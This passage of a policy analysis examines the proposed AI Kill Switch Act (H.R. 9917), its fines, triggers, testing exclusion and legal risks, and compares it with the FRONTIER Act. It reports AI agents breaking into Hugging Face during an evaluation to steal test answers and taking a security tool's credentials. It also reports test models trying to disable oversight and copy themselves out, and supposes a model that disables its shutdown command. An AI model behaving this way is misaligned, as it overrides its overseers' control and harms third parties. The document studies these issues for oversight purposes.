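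The duty to preserve the weights lets investigators run the model again and try to reproduce what it did. It also makes a shutdown under the bill reversible, because the developer keeps a working copy.

Once the developer confirms that it has complied, DHS must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. DHS has no duty to verify compliance if the developer never confirms it, though it could still open an investigation and issue subpoenas. DHS must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

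The bill also does not specify when an order ends. It sets no expiration date for an order, no schedule for review and no test a developer must meet to restore its service. In June, Lieu and three colleagues had to ask the Commerce Department what would bring Anthropic's models back, and a developer under a DHS order would have to ask DHS the same question about its own service.

### Whether the fines are large enough

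DHS could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, and up to $20 million for each day it defied an emergency order. DHS would first have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider factors such as the seriousness of the violation, the company's good faith and its past record.

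For the biggest developers, these are modest sums. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $185 million a day. The maximum fine for defying an order is about 11% of that, which Anthropic took in every two and a half hours or so. If a single model brought in more than 11% of the company's revenue, Anthropic would lose more revenue by turning it off than it would pay in fines for leaving it on. (Revenue is not profit, and running a model is expensive, so the true break-even point would be higher.)

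The same fine would be severe for the smallest companies the bill covers. A company that earns $500 million a year from its technology earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would affect companies more evenly.

A large company would still have good reasons to obey. DHS can refer a violation to the attorney general, who can ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". That could include an injunction, and executives who ignore one risk being held in contempt. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, an injunction is likely to matter more than the fine.

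A clause on compliance creates a more serious weakness. If a "technical defect" leads to a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill does not count it as a violation. Suppose DHS orders a shutdown and the switch fails because of a software fault. Read literally, the clause would let the company spend 30 days repairing the switch and owe nothing, although a company that defied an order for 30 days could owe $600 million. A court might read the clause more narrowly, because the same sentence excuses trivial violations and Congress presumably had small faults in mind. A broken off switch is a serious fault, and Congress could easily exclude emergency orders from the clause.

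### Why a risk is not enough

Under the bill's text, DHS may issue an order only if it determines that a covered incident "has occurred"; the risk of one is not enough. The sponsors have described a broader power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Lieu's op-ed refers to a model that "poses a catastrophic risk".

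Even with the bill in force, the government would probably still have had to use export law in the June episode. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 over the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, nobody had reported any deaths or large losses. The model was not hiding anything or resisting shutdown, and it was doing what the researchers had manipulated it into doing. DHS might have argued that the model was disobeying Anthropic's instructions in a high-stakes context, but the researchers' work could easily count as structured testing, which the bill excludes. Yet the sponsors claim in their announcement that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the June episode and the July breach.

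Lieu compares his bill to the powers of agencies that order contaminated food off the shelves and recall cars with serious safety defects. Regulators can recall a car with faulty brakes before anyone is hurt, because the defect itself creates the risk. H.R. 9917 likewise allows action before anyone is hurt when a system resists or deceives the people running it, but not when the danger comes from people misusing a system that works as they want.

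His promise to "restrict first" and shut down only as a last resort also goes further than the bill. The bill requires an order to be proportionate, but it does not require DHS to try a milder measure first or explain why one would fail.

Congress could close much of the gap with words already in the bill. The graduated measures that DHS must consider are for cases with "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". Congress could use the same standard to let DHS order the milder measures, such as throttling a model or disabling one capability, and reserve full shutdowns for incidents that have already happened. This would give officials more discretion, and evidence of a risk can be uncertain, as the dispute over the danger of the Fable 5 jailbreak shows. But a mistaken order would do less damage if it only throttled a model than if it shut the model down.

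### The July breach under the bill

The definitions of a covered incident and a loss-of-control scenario both exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) concluded that the breach might not qualify for a shutdown order. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reached much the same conclusion about any identical future event.

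The timing may explain the mismatch, because the sponsors wrote the bill for systems in public use before their best example, which involved a system in a laboratory, became public. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. Despite the article's title, Lieu and Moran introduced the bill only after both disclosures.

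DHS would have one good argument for applying the bill anyway. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and the agents had left OpenAI's controlled environment when they reached the internet. A court could decide that the test ended there. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define or limit to a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the test when they broke into Hugging Face, since they were looking for the test's answers.

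Even if DHS won that argument, it would still have to show that the agents were pursuing a goal OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI wanted them to solve the test, and they were trying to do that. It did not intend them to steal the answers, but the bill doesn't specify whether an unintended method counts as an unintended goal. OpenAI could also point out that the bill covers companies that make their technology available to others, and that it had not offered the research prototype to anyone.

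An order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it would have required OpenAI to confirm that everything was off and DHS to check. An inspector who asked for a list of every running copy might have found the last version of the prototype sooner than OpenAI did.

The same exclusion probably covers the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, which Lieu also cites, because they too happened during security tests. The exclusion also creates a problem for systems already on the market. If a company tested a model that millions of people use and found that it disabled its shutdown command in a third of the trials, the company would not have to report this to DHS, and DHS could not issue an order until the model did the same thing outside a test.

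Excluding tests makes sense because red teams deliberately provoke dangerous behavior, and companies would have an incentive to test less if they had to report every success as an incident. But this only justifies excluding behavior that stays inside the test. Congress could add that the exclusion ends when a system reaches computers outside the test environment without authorization. The requirement would then cover the Hugging Face breach but still exclude ordinary red-teaming.

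### New models, new companies and the annual rules

To fall under the bill, a company must have earned $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. That phrase could refer to the particular system or to all of the company's covered systems together. Broadband Breakfast describes the test as revenue from the system itself, while TechRepublic describes it as revenue from qualifying AI technology in general.

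If the revenue must come from the particular system, the bill would not cover any model in the calendar year of its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. Had the bill been law, Anthropic's duty to be able to shut down Fable 5 would not have begun until January 2027, and then only if the model had earned $500 million in its first seven months. Developers often replace their best models within a year, so some models would be obsolete before the law applied to them.

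Under the other reading, a company counts revenue from all its covered systems. Anthropic's sales of older models could then make it a covered entity, and its duties would extend to Fable 5 from the day of release. This reading makes more sense, and a court would probably prefer it, because the alternative exempts the newest and most capable models. Congress could settle the matter by referring to revenue from "any covered technology".

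Under either reading, the Act would not cover a new company with no sales. A well-funded startup could train a frontier model for years and use it internally without having any obligations to DHS. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls a similar gap in an earlier House draft the "Ilya loophole" and reports that the FRONTIER Act closes it by setting no minimum revenue for its most basic duties.

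DHS could fix some of this by rule. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after, it must update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology". In doing so, it must consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do, how companies release their weights, and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A startup with no revenue could do such work, so Congress apparently expects DHS to look beyond sales. DHS could lower the revenue threshold, count a company's investment as well as its sales, or replace the $100 million test with one based on capabilities.

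DHS has less clear authority to drop the revenue test entirely. The bill lets it "update" the definitions, and a company could argue that removing one of three conditions goes beyond an update. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1994, when it held that the Federal Communications Commission's power to "modify" certain requirements allowed only moderate changes. The bill's instruction to consider national security would help DHS in court, but the company might keep its exemption until the courts decided.

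The annual rules can't change the bill's triggers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would determine which companies, models and security incidents the bill covers, but the text gives CISA that power only over companies and models. If the exclusion for testing or the definition of loss of control turned out to be wrong, only Congress could change it.

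### Supporters and prospects

The bill's backers are mostly groups that work on AI safety. The sponsors' announcement includes statements from the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. Bhargava says that some companies already ask AI vendors to include shutdown provisions in their contracts, which is some evidence for his claim. She also expects opposition, because building these controls is costly and existing systems often lack them.

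Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. These results are reasonable evidence that companies should have a working switch, but DHS could not use them to justify an order under the bill.

Lieu often cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters, including majorities in both parties, supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As he describes it, the poll concerned companies' ability to shut systems down, so it does not show that voters would trust DHS to decide when to use that ability.

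Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill that left that decision to the companies. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that he would seek unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Kennedy believed no other AI bill could pass before the election, and probably not in the lame-duck session either. The bill's name was the AI Emergency Button Act, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, a 2026 article in The Express Tribune. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked it on September 16.

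A switch under the companies' own control could not get through the Senate quickly, so one that DHS can order them to use will probably need a full debate and 60 votes. Even before Paul's objection, few senators expected to find time for AI. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on the general pattern: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

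H.R. 9917 has been before the House Homeland Security Committee since its introduction. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that it was "a common sense idea" that Congress could pass in the lame-duck session. That looks unlikely with a month left and no committee vote. He will be better placed to advance the bill in January, when House Democrats will control which bills reach the floor. They elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18.

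Lieu is also preparing a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure, and plans to release it before the end of the year. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that he wants Congress to set broad standards and leave the details to agencies, because specific requirements might need revision as the technology changes. H.R. 9917 follows that approach in defining the companies and systems it covers, but not in defining the incidents that allow DHS to act.

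## Objections to a federal shutdown order and the replies

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security take a widely used model offline before any court had seen the evidence. Some critics fear that an administration would use this power against companies it dislikes. Others doubt that an order would reach the most dangerous copies of a model, that customers could cope with the outage, or that officials could judge an incident in time.

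### A power to punish companies

The day after the bill's introduction, the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warned that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the bill, since DHS must first find that a covered incident has occurred. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raised a more specific objection, that the power would go to an administration that had already blacklisted Anthropic from federal use and branded it "radical left". Critics worried that a shutdown order could become a political weapon.

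That dispute began with a contract in which Anthropic barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On March 3, he determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

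Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. According to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*, she found that the company would probably succeed on all three legal theories she considered: that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company due process and exceeded its powers under the statute. The department's records cited Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", according to the ruling as quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Lin called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

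Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reported that on April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend a parallel designation while the case continued. On September 25 the court upheld that designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* attributed the different rulings partly to the different statutes behind the two designations. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, called the outcome troubling because it widened the range of conduct that can make a supplier a "risk".

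These cases concern government purchasing, where courts usually give officials more freedom than when officials take a product away from everyone. But they illustrate the fear that a shutdown power would be abused. Officials may have both a security concern and a grudge, and judges who examine the same dispute may disagree about how much each mattered.

### How far the bill's safeguards go

The first protection is the list of triggers. A hostile secretary could hardly invent ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but could much more easily find that a system had concealed something from a monitor or pursued an unintended goal, because neither requires any harm. Companies would have to report such episodes to DHS, so an official looking for a pretext could search those reports.

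The rule that an order must be proportionate to the incident is more useful than the required report to Congress. If a coding agent once hid an error from its monitor, a court would probably not accept that as grounds for shutting down everything its developer sells. The report could embarrass an official who acted in bad faith, but it would not restore a service that the order had shut down.

One clause also creates a risk for users. After a covered incident, DHS could order a company to suspend accounts that DHS considers likely to break the law or even the product's terms of service. An official might try to include a journalist or a campaign group whose account had little to do with the incident. The proportionality rule should prevent that, but the House bill gives only the company a right to petition DHS or go to the appeals court, so a suspended user would have to find another legal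 route.

The lack of a hearing before an order takes effect is probably constitutional. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a dangerous surface mine immediately, because the danger was urgent and the operator could get a prompt hearing afterward. The bill gives companies less protection after an order. DHS can reject a petition by staying silent, so a company might reach court without hearing DHS's reasons.

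### What court review is worth while the order stands

A company could ask the D.C. Circuit to suspend an order immediately, but Anthropic's experience there is discouraging. In April, the judges agreed that its case needed a speedy decision, yet they left the designation in place and took another five and a half months to rule. They ruled 206 days after Hegseth's determination, when the department's 180-day period for removing the products had already ended.

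A shutdown order that lasted 206 days could use up much of a frontier model's commercial life. Customers would have moved to competitors, and winning in court later would not bring them back. The bill does not require the court to act faster in such a case, though it might well do so, since losing every customer is a much greater injury than losing one.

A developer that suspected retaliation would probably have to start in the D.C. Circuit instead of before a trial judge like Lin, because when Congress sends challenges to an agency's orders to a particular appeals court, usually only that court can hear them. Appeals courts normally work from the agency's record and do not hear witnesses, so it would be harder to prove a motive that officials had kept out of that record.

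A good reply from supporters is that the government can already do something similar with fewer rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's argument that the June export order showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. By that measure, a list of triggers and a right of appeal would be an improvement. But the bill would not repeal or limit the export powers, so an administration that could not show a covered incident could still send another letter like Lutnick's.

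Leaving the decision to companies is also dangerous. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says that incentives are "just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown hurts a company's competitive position and disrupts its operations. Someone outside the company therefore needs the power to order a shutdown. It is hard to see how the bill could work without that power, which is a reason to constrain it carefully rather than remove it.

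### Copies outside the developer's control

Congress inherited the argument about reach from California. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe and to build in an "off switch" for AI that went rogue, as the law professor Mark Lemley explained in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*

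The technology trade group NetChoice objected that with mandatory kill switches "no one would develop open-source AI", because competitors could shut down one another's work. The article *Innovation Can't Win* counted SB 1047 among the laws that would have damaged open source, and criticized the bill for holding developers liable when other people misused their models.

These fears did not apply to the bill that passed, because legislators had narrowed the duty. In the final text, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping the copies and modified versions that the developer itself controlled. A company that published its weights would not have had to control the copies other people downloaded. If the bill had required that, the fears would have been well founded, because nobody could have published weights on those terms.

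This answered the objection about open-source development but left a safety risk unaddressed. If someone had modified a published model and used it to attack power companies, the original developer could have complied fully with SB 1047 while the attacks continued.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for other reasons. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and so would apply strict rules to a large model's most basic functions. Both criticisms apply to the AI Kill Switch Act, which also defines its covered systems by cost. Newsom did not reject off switches in principle, and on September 18, 2026, he issued an executive order to advance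 the creation of one. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists the order among the recent proposals.

The problem extends beyond published weights, because developers also license closed models to companies that modify them and run them on rented machines. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the developer's contract may govern what the customer can sell without giving the developer any means of stopping the system. They add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those where it could have been trained. Someone who stole the weights could run them in the same places and would not be bound by a contract.

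Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS can address an order only to the covered entity. If a copy of the model is running in someone else's data center, the developer may be unable to obey, and the data center's owner has no duty to. Foreign models are even harder to reach with an order. When the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reflected the worry that a national switch would not protect a country from systems created in the United States. Americans face the same problem with systems built elsewhere.

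Lieu replies that closed models are the urgent problem. When he called for the bill's passage in August, he pointed specifically to "advanced closed-weight models", according to his office. Vermeer similarly thinks local interventions could have been enough for the incidents so far, and says that a cutoff at a single site can be as simple as unplugging a cable. He considers a worldwide cutoff "almost impossible".

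This is a sound defense of a limited law, because a brake that works on the most capable hosted models is worth having even if it does not stop the others. The defense becomes less persuasive as capable models spread to more machines, and it does not support the broader promise that the government could shut down any rogue system.

### Customers who depend on the model

Two op-eds argue that an AI kill switch would itself endanger infrastructure. In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists favor rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* warns that as AI agents spread into banks, power grids and water systems, the bill would build a point of failure into all of them.

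The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993, with a back door that let the government read messages. A year later, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw that let users disable the government's access and keep the encryption. The op-ed incorrectly describes the flaw as letting unauthorized parties exploit the back door. The episode is therefore better evidence that people can evade a mandated control than that outsiders will seize it.

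The comparison also fits hosted AI poorly, as the op-ed partly concedes. Clipper added a new way into other people's equipment, whereas the operator of a hosted model can already stop its own servers. The bill would have DHS send the company an order rather than give officials direct control. Still, a company that centralizes its shutdown controls creates a tempting target, because anyone who steals the right credentials could cause a nationwide outage. Requiring two authorized people to approve a full shutdown would reduce that risk but make the shutdown somewhat slower.

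A lawful shutdown could do harm as well. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operating rooms and summarize patients' records. If the model stops, the hospital's software needs somewhere else to send its requests:

- An earlier version from the same developer is the quickest replacement, since it accepts the same kinds of request, but it may share the fault that prompted the order.
- A competitor's model is less likely to share the fault. The hospital must have tested it in advance, however, and the competitor may run short of computing power if thousands of customers arrive in the same hour.
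- Staff can take over by hand, provided that someone has kept the procedures up to date and practiced them.

The hospital also has to know what AI it depends on before it can arrange a backup. Monique Bhargava, the Reed Smith lawyer, told TechTarget that larger companies do not always know when a vendor has turned on AI features in its products.

Graduated measures reduce the harm by stopping less of the system. DHS might first order the developer to stop the agent from changing records while still letting it read them. If that failed, the developer could refuse new tasks but let current ones finish, or move hospitals to a backup before cutting them off. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommend asking which measure would halt the incident with the least disruption. But nobody can reliably choose the narrowest measure without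 knowing the cause, and every gentler step that fails leaves a dangerous system running longer.

The bill requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rule on shutdown capabilities, but not when it issues a shutdown order, which is where the requirement belongs. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but that test does not include the harm the shutdown would cause. SB 1047 was better on this point because it required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

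The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models is only mild reassurance, because Fable 5 had been on sale for just three days and few customers could have built much around it. Shutting down a model after a year of heavy use would be a much harder test. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised concerns about business continuity when the bill appeared.

Foreign customers have an additional worry because they have no vote in the country that controls the switch. The CyberScoop op-ed asks which foreign government would want to run American agents on those terms. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported a day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to play down fears of an American "kill switch". A statute with narrow triggers might alarm foreign customers less than the June letter, which cut them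 all off with hardly any explanation. The statute would be more reassuring if Congress also limited the use of export controls for the same purpose.

### Whether the switch would work

A shutdown mechanism must work even if the AI system resists it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported concern that future models could become sophisticated enough to bypass one. According to Axios, MuleSoft already claims that the "kill order holds" in its product for agents, even if an agent tries to evade it. A regulator would want evidence before relying on such a claim.

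A **drill** would supply some of it. The company would shut down a model completely, then search its own and its suppliers' machines for anything still running. The results would include how long the full stop took, how many forgotten copies turned up and which services failed unexpectedly. OpenAI's search for copies of its prototype in July amounted to an unplanned drill. If regulators did not announce the date, they would also learn whether the person on call overnight had the authority to act. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch system work.

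Drills interrupt service, so companies would prefer to run them on an old model or a small share of their traffic, which makes the drills less informative. Even a full drill shows only that the switch works when nothing is interfering with it.

An audit can examine that remaining question indirectly. Inspectors would check whether the shutdown controls use separate credentials and machines that the model cannot reach, and whether the company's list of running copies is complete. OpenAI's agents had obtained credentials for one of the company's security tools, so inspectors cannot assume this separation exists. But an audit only describes a company's systems on the day of the visit, and engineers change them constantly.

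**Hardware controls** would depend less on the developer's software. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a center on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a keep-alive signal. Each data-center chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop if none came. As with Otis's elevator brake, losing the connection triggers the stop. Researchers who proposed licensed chips in 2024 suggested that a chip might also disable itself if someone tampered with it, according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*.

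Tests could show whether a computer with such a chip stops when its permission lapses, but not whether every relevant computer has the chip, and replacing existing hardware would take years. The design would also strengthen two of the earlier objections, because a fault in the signal could stop every hospital's AI at once, and an official could shut down a company by not renewing its permission.

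Cutting the power is a poor substitute for other shutdown controls. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power fast enough to stop an escaped AI system. In two recent events, on-site backup generators or batteries kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. The researchers put grid disconnection last, after monitoring, blocking credentials, and shutting down the model, the facility and its network links. They consider a court order the realistic way to force a company to act if it refuses, but that takes time. They also criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

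### Whether CISA could judge an incident within hours

The CyberScoop op-ed argues that the bill gives CISA far too much discretion to decide what counts as a frontier AI risk. It notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, has not finished its security standards for agents. CISA would have to judge how an agent failed before the government had agreed on how a secure agent should work.

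CISA has experience with urgent decisions. In December 2020, after hackers corrupted network software from the company SolarWinds, it ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products immediately and report back by noon the next day. But the order covered the government's own computers, and it came after outside security experts had identified the fault and the hackers had been active for months. CISA also lost about a third of its staff during 2025, which must have made it harder to recruit and keep people who understand frontier models.

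To issue a sensible order, an official has to answer the questions set out by Feldgoise and colleagues: where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it, who controls that measure and how to confirm that it has worked. The July breach shows how hard even the first can be. During the week before anyone traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, even an expert staff at CISA would not have known where to send an order. The main obstacle then was a lack of information, and the power to order shutdowns would not have provided it.

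OpenAI's staff had far better information than CISA would have, and they still let the test continue after a security alert in June. This suggests that CISA would rarely interpret the early signs better than a developer. But CISA would have no revenue at stake, so it could act on signs that a company had reasons to excuse.

Nitzberg observes that people may have to decide on a shutdown before they have all the facts. CISA could probably make that decision responsibly for a short, limited restriction, where a mistake would do little harm. It is much less likely to know enough within hours to justify cutting off everyone's access to a major model indefinitely.

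### What redrafting could fix

Congress could address much of the fear of abuse by making orders expire, for example after 14 days unless DHS persuaded a court to extend them. This would put the burden of going to court on the government. The law could also require DHS to give written reasons within a day and report to Congress within a week, and it could give users their own right to appeal if DHS suspended their accounts. An order would still take effect before a judge had reviewed it, and Congress could not remove that risk without removing the emergency power.

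The problem of dependence mostly calls for planning. The bill could require DHS to weigh the harm from a shutdown before every order and explain why a narrower measure would not work. It could also require developers to test their fallback arrangements with hospitals and utilities. The annual rule on shutdown capabilities could include mandatory drills and outside audits, though these would give limited assurance about a system that resisted shutdown.

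Expertise depends partly on money and staff, which a bill can authorize but not create immediately. Congress could name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a required adviser and have the two agencies keep a joint team on call. It could also shorten the 15-day reporting deadline to a few hours for incidents still in progress. The shorter deadline would help CISA more than any new power, but only for incidents that companies notice.

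The objection that a shutdown law cannot overcome is that some copies of a model would be beyond its reach. Congress could let DHS send orders to cloud providers and data centers as well as developers, and those orders would cover copies on identifiable machines in the United States. But DHS could not recall weights from private computers or switch off a model in another country.

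## The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act on corrective orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, another House bill, already includes some of the changes that the AI Kill Switch Act needs, such as orders that expire and written reasons for issuing them. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend a dangerous model, but most of the bill deals with what should happen before that. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and the larger ones would also have to write safety plans and submit to outside audits. These requirements would give officials some information about a model before they had to decide whether to stop it.

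Two other proposals and a set of revisions share this approach but are at different stages. H.R. 9925 and the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) have full legal text. Representative Lori Trahan's revisions to H.R. 9925, released on November 19, 2026, are a section-by-section summary. The SAFE AI Act, which three other members announced the same day, is an outline, so its wording is not public.

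### From the Great American AI Act to H.R. 9925

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, began with a discussion draft dated June 2, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It was 269 pages long, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It covered frontier models, workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its requirements for large frontier developers applied to companies with more than $500 million in gross revenue.

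Much of the opposition concerned state law. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it did too little to justify displacing state safeguards, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, with two cosponsors from each party. They narrowed the preemption clause and cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

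### Three sizes of developer

H.R. 9925 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Their duties grow with their size, measured over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Minimum size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents |
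| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Also hire a licensed organization to judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

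A startup with no sales would have to report incidents, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not require it to do. But it could spend $20 billion on development without needing a safety framework or an auditor, because the second tier covers a company based on its revenue as well as its spending.

The bill counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, while Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill leaves unclear whether to count it. But the threshold is as high as the one in their bill, which would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it, but only Congress could lower it.

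The one-way rule protects small companies from an official who wants to regulate more of them. The sponsors' announcement, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, includes praise for a bill that lets smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". Congress could protect small companies just as well by letting the under secretary lower the computing threshold while leaving the spending thresholds alone.

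### Safety frameworks and two kinds of audit

A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company decides that a model is too dangerous to release or use internally, how it protects the weights, and how it responds to incidents. The company would write the framework, but the under secretary would set minimum requirements by regulation within 180 days of enactment. The company would then be legally required to follow its framework.

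The bill does not explicitly require a shutdown capability. The under secretary could probably add one to the minimum requirements, since frameworks must cover incident response.

The annual audit checks whether a large developer has followed its framework. A company with a weak framework could pass easily if the framework met the federal minimum. For very large developers, the bill adds a second review by an independent verification organization licensed by the under secretary. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) notes that this review covers both whether the company has followed its safety practices and whether those practices are good enough.

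"Good enough" means that the company must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. This is a sensible way to compare ordinary products, but evaluators would find the calculation very hard. They would have to weigh faster drug discovery, for example, against a small chance of a catastrophe, with no agreed way to measure either. A company could justify a considerable risk by predicting enormous benefits.

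The evaluator must report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended corrections. The evaluator then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate.

The bill penalizes a company for failing to answer, but it does not clearly penalize one that answers but declines to make the correction. The evaluator must alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the danger is serious but not imminent, the original bill provides no obvious way to compel a repair. The under secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, but the bill does not specify whether those rules apply to developers or to the evaluators they hire.

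The second review would also start late. A very large developer would have a year to hire an evaluator, starting when the under secretary first licenses one with room for a client. The duty to hire would never begin if nobody qualified for a license. If the department took the full 180 days to write its rules and issued a license the next day, the company might not need an evaluator until 18 months after enactment, and the first report could take another six months.

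### When the original bill can stop a model

The original text would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

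This threshold is much higher than the AI Kill Switch Act's ten deaths or $100 million. But the secretary could act before the harm happened, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would let DHS act only after a covered incident. The secretary could also halt a training run or stop a company's own staff from using an unreleased model, and the bill has no general exemption for testing. If H.R. 9925 had been law in July, the secretary could have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests, but only if the agents' behavior showed an imminent risk of harm on that scale. The damage at Hugging Face was far below that threshold.

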